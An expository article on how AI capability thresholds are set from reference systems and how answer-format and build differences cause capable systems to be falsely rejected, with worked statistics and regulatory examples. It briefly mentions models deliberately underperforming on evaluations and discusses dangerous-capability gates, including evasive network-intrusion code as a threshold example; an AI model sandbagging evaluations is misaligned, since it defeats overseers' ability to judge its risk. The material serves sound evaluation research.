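# Capability thresholds in AI evaluation and the false rejection of differently trained systems

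## What a reference-calibrated threshold is and how it can reject a capable system

A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what an AI system can do. People mostly run these evaluations to inform a decision. Developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to judge whether a system can take over a particular task, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. The threshold, or cut score, is the score at which the decision changes.

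Evaluators can't tell much from a raw score about where to set a threshold, since even a weak system could score 80% on a test of trivially easy questions. So they often base the threshold on the scores of a reference system they already know, which may be an earlier model that did the job well enough, a family of models, or a group of human experts. A threshold set this way is reference-calibrated. The method assumes that a given score means the same thing for a new system as for the reference. Where that assumption fails, a system just as capable as the reference can score below the threshold for reasons unrelated to the capability.

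### Capability and performance

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation from capability-oriented evaluation. Performance-oriented evaluation reports how well a system did on a test, such as the percentage of a set of mazes it solved. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to report a property of the system, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. If the test is changed to use easier mazes, the percentage will rise, but the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve should stay the same.

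Nobody can observe a capability directly. Evaluators have to infer it from behaviour on particular tasks, each of which draws on several abilities at once. They need this inference because decision-makers care about what the system will do after the test.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence (roughly what this subject calls capability) as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics can perform badly despite having it. They argue that language model researchers use this distinction almost exclusively to discount good results and seldom to question bad ones, which they attribute to a reasonable fear of reading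 human qualities into machines. If evaluators don't question bad results, a threshold can reject a capable system that performed badly.

Hu and Frank tested whether language models track subject-verb agreement, first by asking the model which of two sentences was better, and then by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Comparing probabilities gave different and often better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model can fail it while still tracking the grammar. Burden gives the more extreme example of a dog, which would score zero on a written intelligence test designed for people, at least partly because it cannot read.

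### A test that accepts only a letter

Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions, and the scoring program accepts only a single letter and marks everything else wrong. The reference system always replies with a single letter. It can answer 80 of the questions correctly, so it scores 80, ignoring lucky guesses. The evaluator sets the threshold at 75 to leave a small margin.

A new system can answer 85 of the questions correctly, more than the reference could. But its developers trained it mainly on conversation, and on one question in five it writes the answer out in words. It loses credit for 17 of its 85 correct answers as a result, so it scores 68 and fails.

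A system's *build* is its architecture, training data, training method and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes). The *score shift* is the average difference in score that builds cause between two equally capable systems. Here it is 17 points, the gap between this system and one that knows the same 85 answers and replies in letters. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computation that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A few worked examples in the prompt, or a short round of fine-tuning, might have recovered all 17 points.

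Real cases are only slightly messier. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) ran the official scoring programs of published benchmarks on the stored outputs of five open vision-language models. The program for ScienceQA, a set of science questions, recognised only the form "The answer is X." and picked an option at random when it could not find that form. One of the models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, mostly put the letter in parentheses and scored 0.448. When they accepted both forms, the same outputs scored 0.743. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore have refused the model under the official scoring and admitted it under the revised scoring. They caution that the frequency of the failure would differ under another prompt.

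Better instructions do not always help. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts, the prompt already asks for the option's letter, but another of the models, Pixtral-12B, still failed to give one on 489 of 1,670 questions. Three of the five models gave clean letters on MMAD, so the rule for unreadable answers did not affect their scores. An evaluator who tested the scoring program on a reference system like those three would have found nothing wrong with the program.

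### Two kinds of gate

What a wrongly low score costs, and whom, depends on the decision attached to the threshold.

At a *qualification gate*, people may use a system only if it scores at or above the threshold. For example, a hospital might replace its transcription software only with something that matches the current product. At a *safeguard gate*, reaching the threshold triggers safeguards or limits on the system, so a low score is convenient for the developer.

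The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains a safeguard gate that compares a new general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with an accepted reference model. According to the European Commission, this part of the code concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on a set of light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and know of no difference in architecture or capabilities that could foreseeably and materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer is exempt from some duties, such as bringing in independent external evaluators.

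A *false negative* is a system that has the capability but is scored as lacking it. This error is a *false rejection* at a qualification gate and a *missed capability* at a safeguard gate. The table shows who is harmed by each error.

| | Qualification gate | Safeguard gate |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has the capability, but the score falls below the threshold** | False rejection: the developer loses the business, and would-be users go without a useful system | Missed capability: the system goes out without safeguards, and outsiders bear the harm |
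| **The system lacks the capability, but the score reaches the threshold** | False acceptance: users rely on work the system cannot do, and so do their clients or patients | Needless safeguards: the developer pays for them, and users put up with the limits |

In the top row, the two gates also differ in who is likely to notice the error. A developer whose good system fails a qualification gate has good reason to go through the outputs, find the answers in words and complain. At a safeguard gate, the same developer gains from the low score, and the people at risk have probably never heard of the test. A score shift of the same size is therefore more likely to go uncorrected at the safeguard gate, where it does more damage.

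In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success on a task proves a system can do at least that much, but failure proves very little, because better elicitation might have produced a success. Their example is a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and memory and reads its outputs. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a system can do, though they soften this claim for misuse by people, where evaluators need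 only be better at elicitation than the attackers are.

False acceptance also matters. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that publicity about language models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and point to three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The lawyers relied on a competence that the system did not have, although no formal gate failed. Lowering every threshold until no capable system fails would lead to more of this misplaced trust.

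### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met the same problem long ago, with tests that one group of people wrote and another group sat. The property they want from a test is measurement invariance: equally capable test-takers have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the definition that Meredith published in 1993, which in the terms used here reads

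F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X is the score, and F is its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of scoring at or below each value. For AI systems, the groups are builds. If the test is invariant, then among systems of equal ability, knowing a system's build doesn't help predict its score. On the letter-only test it helps a great deal, because among systems that know 85 answers, the letter-writers average 85 and the word-writers 68.

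The equality covers the whole distribution, not only the average. Two builds of equal ability could have the same average while one is more erratic. If the threshold lies below that average, the more erratic build will usually fail more often.

A gap between the scores of two builds does not by itself break the equality, because the definition compares only builds of equal ability, and one of the two may be less capable. Nobody can observe ability directly, so testing for invariance takes some statistical work.

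Sühr and colleagues also give a simple linear model of how a score on one question arises:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is ability, αᵢ is a baseline for question i, λᵢ is how steeply the score on that question rises with ability, and εᵢ is noise. A build can change αᵢ or λᵢ. If it lowers the baseline, every system of that build loses the same number of points, but if it flattens the slope, the loss grows with ability. The letter-only test has the second effect. A system that knows a share θ of the answers and writes a share w of them in words scores (1 − w)θ, so it loses wθ. If w is one fifth, a system that knows half the answers loses 10 points and one that knows 85% loses 17.

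Researchers sometimes settle for metric invariance, a weaker property that requires only the slopes to match. This is not enough for a threshold, because a lower baseline alone can put all of a build's scores below the threshold.

Invariance can also fail on individual questions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) attributes this to a bias or ambiguity in the item that affects one group.

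It is largely an open question whether today's benchmarks are invariant across builds, and Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming that they are. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law will raise its average, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. This argument is based on the benchmark's composition and does not measure the size of the problem. For versions of a benchmark in different languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports no known systematic application of invariance testing to language models.

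### Random error and score shift

Every score contains some luck, and it is tempting to treat a score shift as more of the same. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, writes an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score, so repeated testing closes in on θ. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations rely on this model without saying so, and that AI systems break it. They propose a more realistic version for a single question i:

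φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The added terms are systematic, and only the last term is random. The wording of the question contributes s, settings such as sampling temperature contribute r, and context such as the system prompt contributes g.

Jo and Wilson describe how one system's score changes with test conditions. A threshold compares two systems, so only the difference between their systematic terms matters. If the letter-only rule had lowered both systems' scores by the same number of points, the evaluator would have set a lower threshold and the rule would not have disadvantaged the newcomer. A test can therefore work perfectly on the reference system and still be badly unfair to a system built differently.

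Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't correct a score shift, and it can make a false rejection more likely. The word-writing system has an expected score of 68, and the threshold is 75. On a new sample of 100 questions, it would pass by chance about 8 times in 100. On 1,000 questions, it would almost never pass, and the evaluator would report a narrow margin of error around a score that understates the system's ability.

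Shifts are also not always small compared with the effects that evaluators want to measure. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports an experiment that put worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, Llama 3.3 70B's actual performance fell by about 0.27 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Failures to read its answers lowered its score by about another 0.53. Without a correction, the study would have ranked it last, although it was the strongest of the models when the prompt contained no examples.

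A shift can also raise scores. When MMAD's official scoring program can't parse a reply, it matches the reply to the option with the most similar spelling. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 such replies without seeing the program's marks. The models had committed to an option in 23% of the replies, but the program had marked 72% of all 110 as correct. Errors like these could lead a qualification gate to accept a system it should reject.

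### When a lower score is deserved

Adding back every point that a system loses to format would be a mistake. If the hospital's records software accepts only a letter as an answer, a system that writes sentences cannot do the job, however much medicine it knows. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) accept that keeping to a format is an important capability in its own right, but object that it contaminates scores meant to measure something else, such as factual knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

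*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separates the two by scoring answers twice. The strict score requires an answer that the program can extract, and the lenient score is used only to diagnose failures. Phi-4-Reasoning often gave no extractable final answer. The authors treat this as a real finding for anyone deploying the model, but they do not count every such case as a reasoning failure.

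The relevant setup also depends on the kind of gate. At a qualification gate, a buyer can fairly ask how the system performs in the setup the buyer will use. At a safeguard gate, the relevant setup includes whatever an attacker might build, so the EU's code requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors as well as the expected context of use. If a model answers only in words, the buyer can fairly give it a low score, but a safeguard evaluator should ignore the format because an attacker can still read the answer.

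Experts sometimes disagree about what a capability includes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average human performance on tasks like these. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool for running code. The lower score is fair if counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Otherwise, the test was also measuring a separate skill, and more data from the same puzzles would not settle whether counting belongs to the capability.

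## Choosing the reference and setting the cut score

Once an evaluator has decided what a capability includes, someone still has to set the cut score. There are several ways to derive it from a reference, and each relies on an assumption about systems that don't resemble the reference.

### The score of an earlier model

The easiest reference to obtain is a model already in use. If a hospital's current transcription software scores 80 on a test, the hospital can require any replacement to score at least 80. But an identical copy of the current software would fail about half the time, because its score would vary randomly around 80. So evaluators often subtract a margin and accept, say, 77. A three-point margin will usually prevent the rejection of a system that scores one point lower because of how it was built, but it does little for one that scores eight points lower.

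At a safeguard gate the comparison runs the other way, and the developer hopes for a low score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the AI developers who belong to that industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. A developer can use one to argue in two ways that a new model's risk is acceptable. The new model may score consistently below a model that the developer already judged safe without safeguards. Or it may score about the same as a model that particular safeguards made safe, provided the developer gives the new model similar ones. (The EU's code of practice has a comparable rule for its safe reference models.)

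If the new model beats every earlier one, the developer has to estimate how far it is from the level of concern. If it is far below that level, a modest gain may not call for deeper testing, since even a large measurement error would not close the gap. If it is closer, a small benchmark gain could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability. Many developers also decide beforehand that a certain size of improvement or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model is from the level of concern. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may err towards testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

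Developers use general benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding to infer how a model would do in a dangerous domain they haven't tested exhaustively. This inference depends on a correlation between general and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can score similarly on general tests even if one has improved in a narrow domain that matters for risk. The correlation also comes from past models, and it may not hold for a model with unusual training data. A small model trained heavily on virology papers could do poorly at mathematics, fall below the safe reference, and still be more useful than the reference to someone building a weapon.

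The report recommends precautions such as using the same prompting techniques on every model and checking whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance. These help, but the same prompt can suit one model much better than another, as Llama 3.3 70B's trouble with worked examples showed. The report comes closest to addressing differences in how models are built when it discusses new kinds of ability, such as computer use or extended reasoning. Models that gain these abilities may need a separate assessment even if they look weaker on traditional benchmarks.

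Developers also implement and score the same benchmark differently. If an evaluator takes a threshold from another lab's published score, some of the gap between that threshold and a new model's score may have nothing to do with either model.

### The score of human experts

Where no earlier model can serve as the reference, people are the obvious choice. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes PhD-level skill in a field such as virology as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice working with the model still performs well below an expert on the key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that lack of expertise still holds would-be attackers back. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as capabilities approach expert level.

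A human score also depends on whether people could look things up, how long they had, what the testers paid them for, and how expert they were. Even a carefully collected average can mislead. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that two tests can have the same human average but very different spreads. Suppose people average 50% on two tests, with everyone scoring exactly 50% on the first and scores spread evenly from 0 to 100% on the second. A system that scores 37.5%, three quarters of the human average, does worse than everyone on the first test but better than more than a third of people on the second.

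People are also built about as differently from a language model as a reference could be, so the same score can reflect different mistakes. An expert who scores 85 on a virology test has probably missed the obscure questions, while a language model with the same score may have answered those correctly and missed something a first-year student would get right. The total score doesn't show whether the model can do the expert's job, because that depends on which mistakes matter in the job.

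### Human difficulty as a scale

One response is to measure how hard a question the system can answer instead of comparing total scores. Burden and colleagues developed a way to do this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and the study proposes a way to measure that ability.

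One method uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model, following written rubrics, rates how much each question demands of several abilities, such as logical reasoning or finding relevant information. To measure one ability, the evaluator excludes questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a failure of arithmetic isn't counted as a failure of reading. The evaluator then groups the remaining questions by their demand level for that ability and calculates the system's success rate at each level. The system's capability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

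Burden and colleagues then propose tying the levels to human success rates, so that about 1 person in 10^*l* could answer a question at level *l*. At level 3, that would be about 1 person in 1,000. Confirming a level 5 question directly would require testing about 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues suggest measuring human success on questions of middling difficulty, fitting a curve and extending it to harder questions. The evaluator must also choose which people to test, since a science question that most of the public can't answer may be easy for graduates.

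A level on this scale means more than a percentage on one benchmark, because an evaluator can change the questions and keep the scale. But human norming only works if questions that are hard for people are also hard for machines. If a system answers many questions that only one in 1,000 people can answer, but fails many that one in ten can, its success rate doesn't fall steadily with human difficulty, and the point where it crosses 50% means little.

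The study sets no threshold, but it shows how much the number of models that count as general-purpose depends on the choice of one. Burden and colleagues scored 15 models on the rubric-based levels (the human norming was still a proposal) and averaged each model's levels. With a threshold anywhere from 3.0 to 3.5, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose. At 4.0, four do, and at 4.5, only OpenAI's o1 does. These counts all stay the same with a geometric or harmonic mean, which penalises a weak area more heavily than the ordinary average.

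They consider 4.0 a sensible cutoff because models that people already regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, seem to begin qualifying around there. But their own table gives GPT-4o 3.90, just below the cutoff, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 would pass with 4.13. The distilled model may be more general than GPT-4o, or its training may suit these questions, and we can't tell which from the averages. Justifying 4.0 this way also reintroduces a reference system, because it bases the cutoff on the scores of familiar models.

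### The competent and careful driver

Vehicle regulators have gone further and tied the approval of real products to a human reference. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to decide which collisions are preventable.

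It offers two models of this driver for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane, and the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. For a cut-in, the first model works as follows.

1. The driver notices the other car once its centre has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
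4. If a collision is less than two seconds away, the driver brakes, reaching 0.774g (a hard stop) within 0.6 seconds. The driver never steers around anything.

At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres during steps 2 and 3. If the simulated driver still avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid the crash too. Otherwise, the scenario counts as unpreventable, though the United Nations expects automated systems to avoid some of these crashes as well. The second model anticipates a possible collision and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s².

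This requirement is less likely than most thresholds to wrongly reject systems with unfamiliar designs. The human reference determines which situations the car has to survive, and the car passes if it survives them. A car that uses radar and reacts in a tenth of a second does not have to brake when a person would.

But the requirement is only as good as the simulated driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) took 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in abruptly, all from a large American study of everyday driving. They removed the real driver's braking from the data and had each simulated driver respond instead.

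The first model didn't brake in four of the 38 events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the real driver 27 times, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

A reference driver that reacts too slowly makes the gate too lax, because crashes that a careful person would have avoided count as unpreventable. One that reacts too quickly makes the gate too strict, and it may fail a car that is as safe as a careful person. The real drivers in the sample weren't picked for their skill. Two thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average or below-average drivers than to careful ones, which makes the first model's crashes look even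 worse.

They argue that an automated car should in general react neither later nor earlier than the benchmark. This recommendation would undo the regulation's main strength. The requirement is a fair check on a model meant to imitate a person, but applied to the car itself, it would fail a system that brakes early because its sensors detected the danger sooner, even if that system never crashed.

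### Judging the test item by item

Experts can also set a cut score without reference scores, by reading the questions. In the Angoff method, each judge estimates the chance that a minimally competent candidate would get each question right, and the cut score is the average of all the estimates. If the judges' estimates for a three-question test average 90%, 60% and 45%, the cut score is 65%.

Methods that use real candidates can give very different cut scores. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) applied several methods to one practical test for physiotherapy students, a 48-item checklist on helping a patient move in bed. It then applied each cut score to the results of 92 earlier students.

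| Method | How it sets the line | Cut score | Earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Nine judges estimate how a minimally competent student would do on each item | 67.8% | 91 of 92 |
| Contrasting groups | The line goes where the scores of students rated "pass" and "fail" overlap | 83.3% | 66 of 92 |
| Borderline group | The line is the average score of students whom examiners rated as borderline | 86.1% | 56 of 92 |

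The number of failures therefore ranges from one to 36 for the same students and the same checklist. Tappan and colleagues found that the examiners' ratings followed the patient-safety items. Each extra point on those items multiplied the odds of a "pass" rating by about 19, although the uncertainty was very wide (from 2 to 157). The total score had no clear effect of its own. The examiners were judging safety, but two of the methods used their judgements to set a cut score on the total. This works as long as safety and the total rise together. They might not in systems built differently, and a cut score on the total would then reject some safe systems and admit some dangerous ones.

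The Angoff method depends heavily on whom the judges picture as a borderline candidate. Physiotherapy teachers have met plenty of borderline students, but nobody has met a borderline AI system of a new kind, so the judges will probably imagine a person or a model they know. On the letter-only test, a judge might give a borderline candidate a 95% chance of getting an easy question right without considering a candidate that answers in words. The cut score would then include points that such a candidate can't get.

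Using language models as judges wouldn't obviously help. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, faculty judges set a cut score of 64.67% and language models set one of 64.48%, and the same 52 of 73 students passed under both. So the models can estimate how hard a question is for a medical student about as well as the faculty can, but estimating how hard it is for an unfamiliar machine is a different task.

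### Contrasting groups

The contrasting-groups method uses real candidates instead of imagined ones. The evaluator tests one group known to be competent and another known not to be, plots each group's scores as a curve, and sets the threshold where the curves cross. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups’ standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, show how to get the error rates from the same curves. The false negative rate is the share of the competent group's curve below the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of the other group's curve above it. At a qualification gate, false positives are false acceptances.

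Suppose that the competent systems in one model family average 80, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the incompetent systems in the same family average 60, also with a standard deviation of 5. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. Because the spreads are equal, the curves cross halfway between the averages, at 70. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed score falls below a point z standard deviations from its average. The share of competent systems that the threshold rejects is then

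Φ((70 − 80) / 5) = Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3%. By symmetry, the threshold also accepts 2.3% of the incompetent systems, so it looks like a very good test.

Now some systems of another build arrive. They are just as competent, but because of their build they average 72, with the same spread. The threshold rejects

Φ((70 − 72) / 5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.345

or 34.5% of them, about 15 times the rate for the reference family. The evaluator had no way to see this coming from the data behind the threshold. Both groups came from one family, and for that family the 2.3% is correct. The evaluator may even have chosen the questions because they separated these two groups well, which could favour the reference family further.

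Lowering the threshold to 62 would cut the newcomers' rejection rate to 2.3%. But 62 is only 0.4 standard deviations above the average score of the incompetent systems in the reference family, so 34.5% of those systems would pass.

Real reference groups are also much less tidy than those in this example. Jørgensen and colleagues recalculated the error rates of published tests of surgical and medical skill, many of which used only about ten experts. In one colonoscopy test, one of 11 trainees and all 10 experts had passed. The fitted curves implied that in larger groups 2.7% of trainees would pass and 6.4% of experts would fail. In another case from the same study, the experts' scores varied so widely that seven of the 10 fell below the cut score.

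On another test, a virtual reality simulator, the curves predicted almost no errors, yet one expert in ten failed. Jørgensen and colleagues treat that expert as an outlier who distorts the observed rate. Someone setting a threshold for AI systems should be slower to do so, because a competent candidate who scores far below the rest may have had a bad day or may do the task in an unusual way. A curve fitted to the other experts' scores will make such a low score look almost impossible.

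The method also needs a way to identify who is competent without relying on the test. For surgeons, years of experience are a rough guide. For AI systems, the best evidence is a record of doing the job, which usually only models that people have already used have. An evaluator can find plenty of incompetent systems by testing small or old models, but competent systems of an unfamiliar build are much harder to find because nobody has let them do the job yet.

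### Starting from the risk or the job

The last approach starts from what the decision-maker wants to achieve or prevent. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator first establishes what decision the test will inform, then describes who might use the system and what harm they might do, which is called a threat model. From the threat model, the evaluator works out which capability would make the critical difference, and then at what level it becomes dangerous.

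Their example concerns software developers who work at a power station or similar site and might turn against it. These people can already program and know the network, so help with either would add little. But they lack the skill to move between machines on the network without setting off an alarm. One possible threshold is therefore that the AI system can write code that does this and very probably evades standard security products.

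Gekker and colleagues say that evaluators should be able to measure such a threshold fairly conveniently, that crossing it should make the threat more likely, and that experts who see the results should agree on whether the system has crossed it. They want any arguments about the definition to happen during test design, before there is a result. Their advice comes from practice in cybersecurity, and they say it still needs experimental validation.

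The same reasoning applies to a qualification gate. The hospital could ask how many wrong drug doses per 10,000 notes its staff could safely catch and correct, and set the threshold there, without looking at the current software's score.

A threshold like this assumes very little about how a system was built, as long as the test measures the outcome itself. Whether code evades security software doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The evaluator still has to bring out the system's best work, and realistic tests are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. It calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model.

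So developers may use the simulations to calibrate a narrower test that takes fewer resources to run, setting the threshold at the score that goes with success in the simulations. Where they have little direct evidence, they may rely on expert judgement and add a safety margin. Either way, the link between the narrower test and the real danger comes from models that people have already studied, and those models become the reference system. A model built differently might succeed in the simulation but score below the threshold on the narrower test, and a developer who runs only that test won't find out.

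## Calculating how often an equally capable system fails

How often a threshold rejects a capable system depends on four quantities: the system's ability, how much the way it was built shifts its score, how much its score varies by chance from run to run, and where the threshold is set. An evaluator who has a number for each can calculate the failure rate in one line.

Let *a* be the system's ability, measured as the average score that reference-built systems of the same ability would get. Let *b* be the score shift, which is negative when a build lowers the score. In the error model of Jo and Wilson, *b* is the sum of the new system's systematic terms minus the sum of the reference system's. If the new system loses one point to the wording of the questions, two to the sampling temperature and three to the system prompt, *b* is −6.

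The rest is noise. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the score varies around *a* + *b*, and the chance that it falls below a threshold *c* is

P(fail) = Φ((c − a − b) / s)

where Φ is the normal probability from the contrasting-groups example. (Jo and Wilson use the letters *s* and *c* for other things.) For a capable system, this is the chance of a false negative.

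Jo and Wilson explain why the wording term usually doesn't average out over many questions. A benchmark normally has one phrasing of each question, and the same people or pipeline produced them all, so the phrasings share a style. A style that causes a system to fail on one question will probably cause it to fail on others. Testing several phrasings of each question may help, but nobody knows the true range of natural phrasings, so the evaluator still has to choose which ones to try.

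Grading errors can also lower a build's score. Suppose that 75% of a build's answers are good, and that the grader wrongly flags those answers 8 percentage points more often than it flags good answers from the reference. The extra errors lower the build's score by 0.75 × 8 = 6 percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a procedure for certifying language models when another language model grades their answers. The procedure uses a small calibration set to estimate how often the grader flags bad answers and how often it wrongly flags good ones, then adjusts the threshold to allow for these errors. But if all the calibration answers come from one build, the adjustment may be wrong for other builds.

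### A pass mark of 70%

Suppose that a buyer sets a pass mark of 70% on a test of 200 questions. In the long run, the reference system answers 75% of such questions correctly. On any particular 200, its score has a standard deviation of

s = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.0306, or 3.06 points

so its chance of failing is

Φ((70 − 75) / 3.06) = Φ(−1.63) ≈ 0.05

A new system has the same ability but loses six points to its build, so it averages 69%. Its standard deviation is slightly larger, at 3.27 points, and its chance of failing is

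Φ((70 − 75 + 6) / 3.27) = Φ(0.31) ≈ 0.62

The new system is as capable as the reference, but it fails about 12 times as often. The normal curve is an approximation; the exact binomial probabilities of failure are about 5% for the reference and 59% for the new system. A six-point shift isn't extreme. In Hasan and Lwowski's study, one model lost almost 30 points because of its answer format.

A buyer worried about chance failures might lengthen the test to 2,000 questions, which cuts both standard deviations to about one point. The reference system then fails about once in eight million tests, but the new system fails 83% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other shifts.

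| Points lost to the build | Average score | Fails with 200 questions | Fails with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 5% | almost never |
| 3 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 69% | 62% | 83% |
| 8 | 67% | 82% | 99.8% |

The reference system's margin over the pass mark is five points. A longer test makes false rejections less likely if the shift in score is smaller than that margin, and more likely if it is larger.

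A buyer who doesn't know the size of the shift can use the formula to find the largest shift that keeps an equally capable system's failure rate below 10%. That limit is about one point on the 200-question test and about 3.7 points on the 2,000-question test. Adding more questions can't raise it above five points. To handle a larger shift, the buyer has to lower the pass mark or remove the shift, for instance by retesting the system in another format.

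The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If they come in batches, such as ten questions on each of 20 passages, the formula usually underestimates the noise.

### Passing several tests

Developers often require a model to pass every test in a suite before they release it. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how many good models this rule rejects. In the main example, each test passes 30% of bad models and fails 5% of good ones. There are 100 bad models for every good one, and the developer wants 99% of the released models to be good. If the tests err independently, eight tests are enough, and 66% of the good models (0.95⁸) pass all eight.

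But a good model that fails one benchmark tends to fail similar ones. Pollanen represents this with a hidden quantity that makes a model's underlying scores on different tests correlate. For a good model, this quantity is how clearly its competence shows up on the suite as a whole. At a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 74 tests to reach the same 99%, and only 30% of good models pass them all. At 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% pass. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates rather than measured.

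Such a correlation could arise from a score shift, since tests that demand the same answer format will all underrate the same systems. An overall survival rate for good models doesn't show which ones survive. Suppose each of the eight tests treats the two systems as the 200-question test above does, with independent noise. The reference system then passes all eight 66% of the time, while the system that loses six points passes all eight about once in 2,300 attempts (0.38⁸).

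Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that still meets the reliability target. With 20 independent tests, that rule requires a system to pass any 15, and almost every good model in the example does. Even under this rule, the shifted system would reach 15 passes in fewer than one attempt in 1,000.

### From one system to a whole build

An evaluator usually has to set one threshold for many systems of differing ability. In 2004, Millsap and Kwok published a method for calculating the error rates of each group when only some of the questions treat the groups alike. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, set it out step by step. In the notation of the linear model given earlier, where each question has a baseline α and a slope λ, it goes like this:

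1. Estimate α, λ and the noise for every question, allowing different values for the two groups only on the questions that treat them differently. Estimate the average ability *m* and the variance of ability *v* in each group as well.
2. Add up the questions. A group's total scores then average Σα + mΣλ, with a variance of v(Σλ)² plus the noise variances of the questions.
3. Treat ability and total score as jointly normal. Draw one line at the ability that counts as competent and another at the cut score, which divides each group into four parts: competent and incompetent members who pass, and competent and incompetent members who fail.
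4. Calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of competent members who pass, and the specificity, which is the share of incompetent members who fail. The false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity.
5. Repeat the calculation for an imaginary test that treats both groups alike, replacing the values that differ with their weighted averages. Leave the groups' abilities as they are. The change in sensitivity and specificity is the effect of the biased questions.

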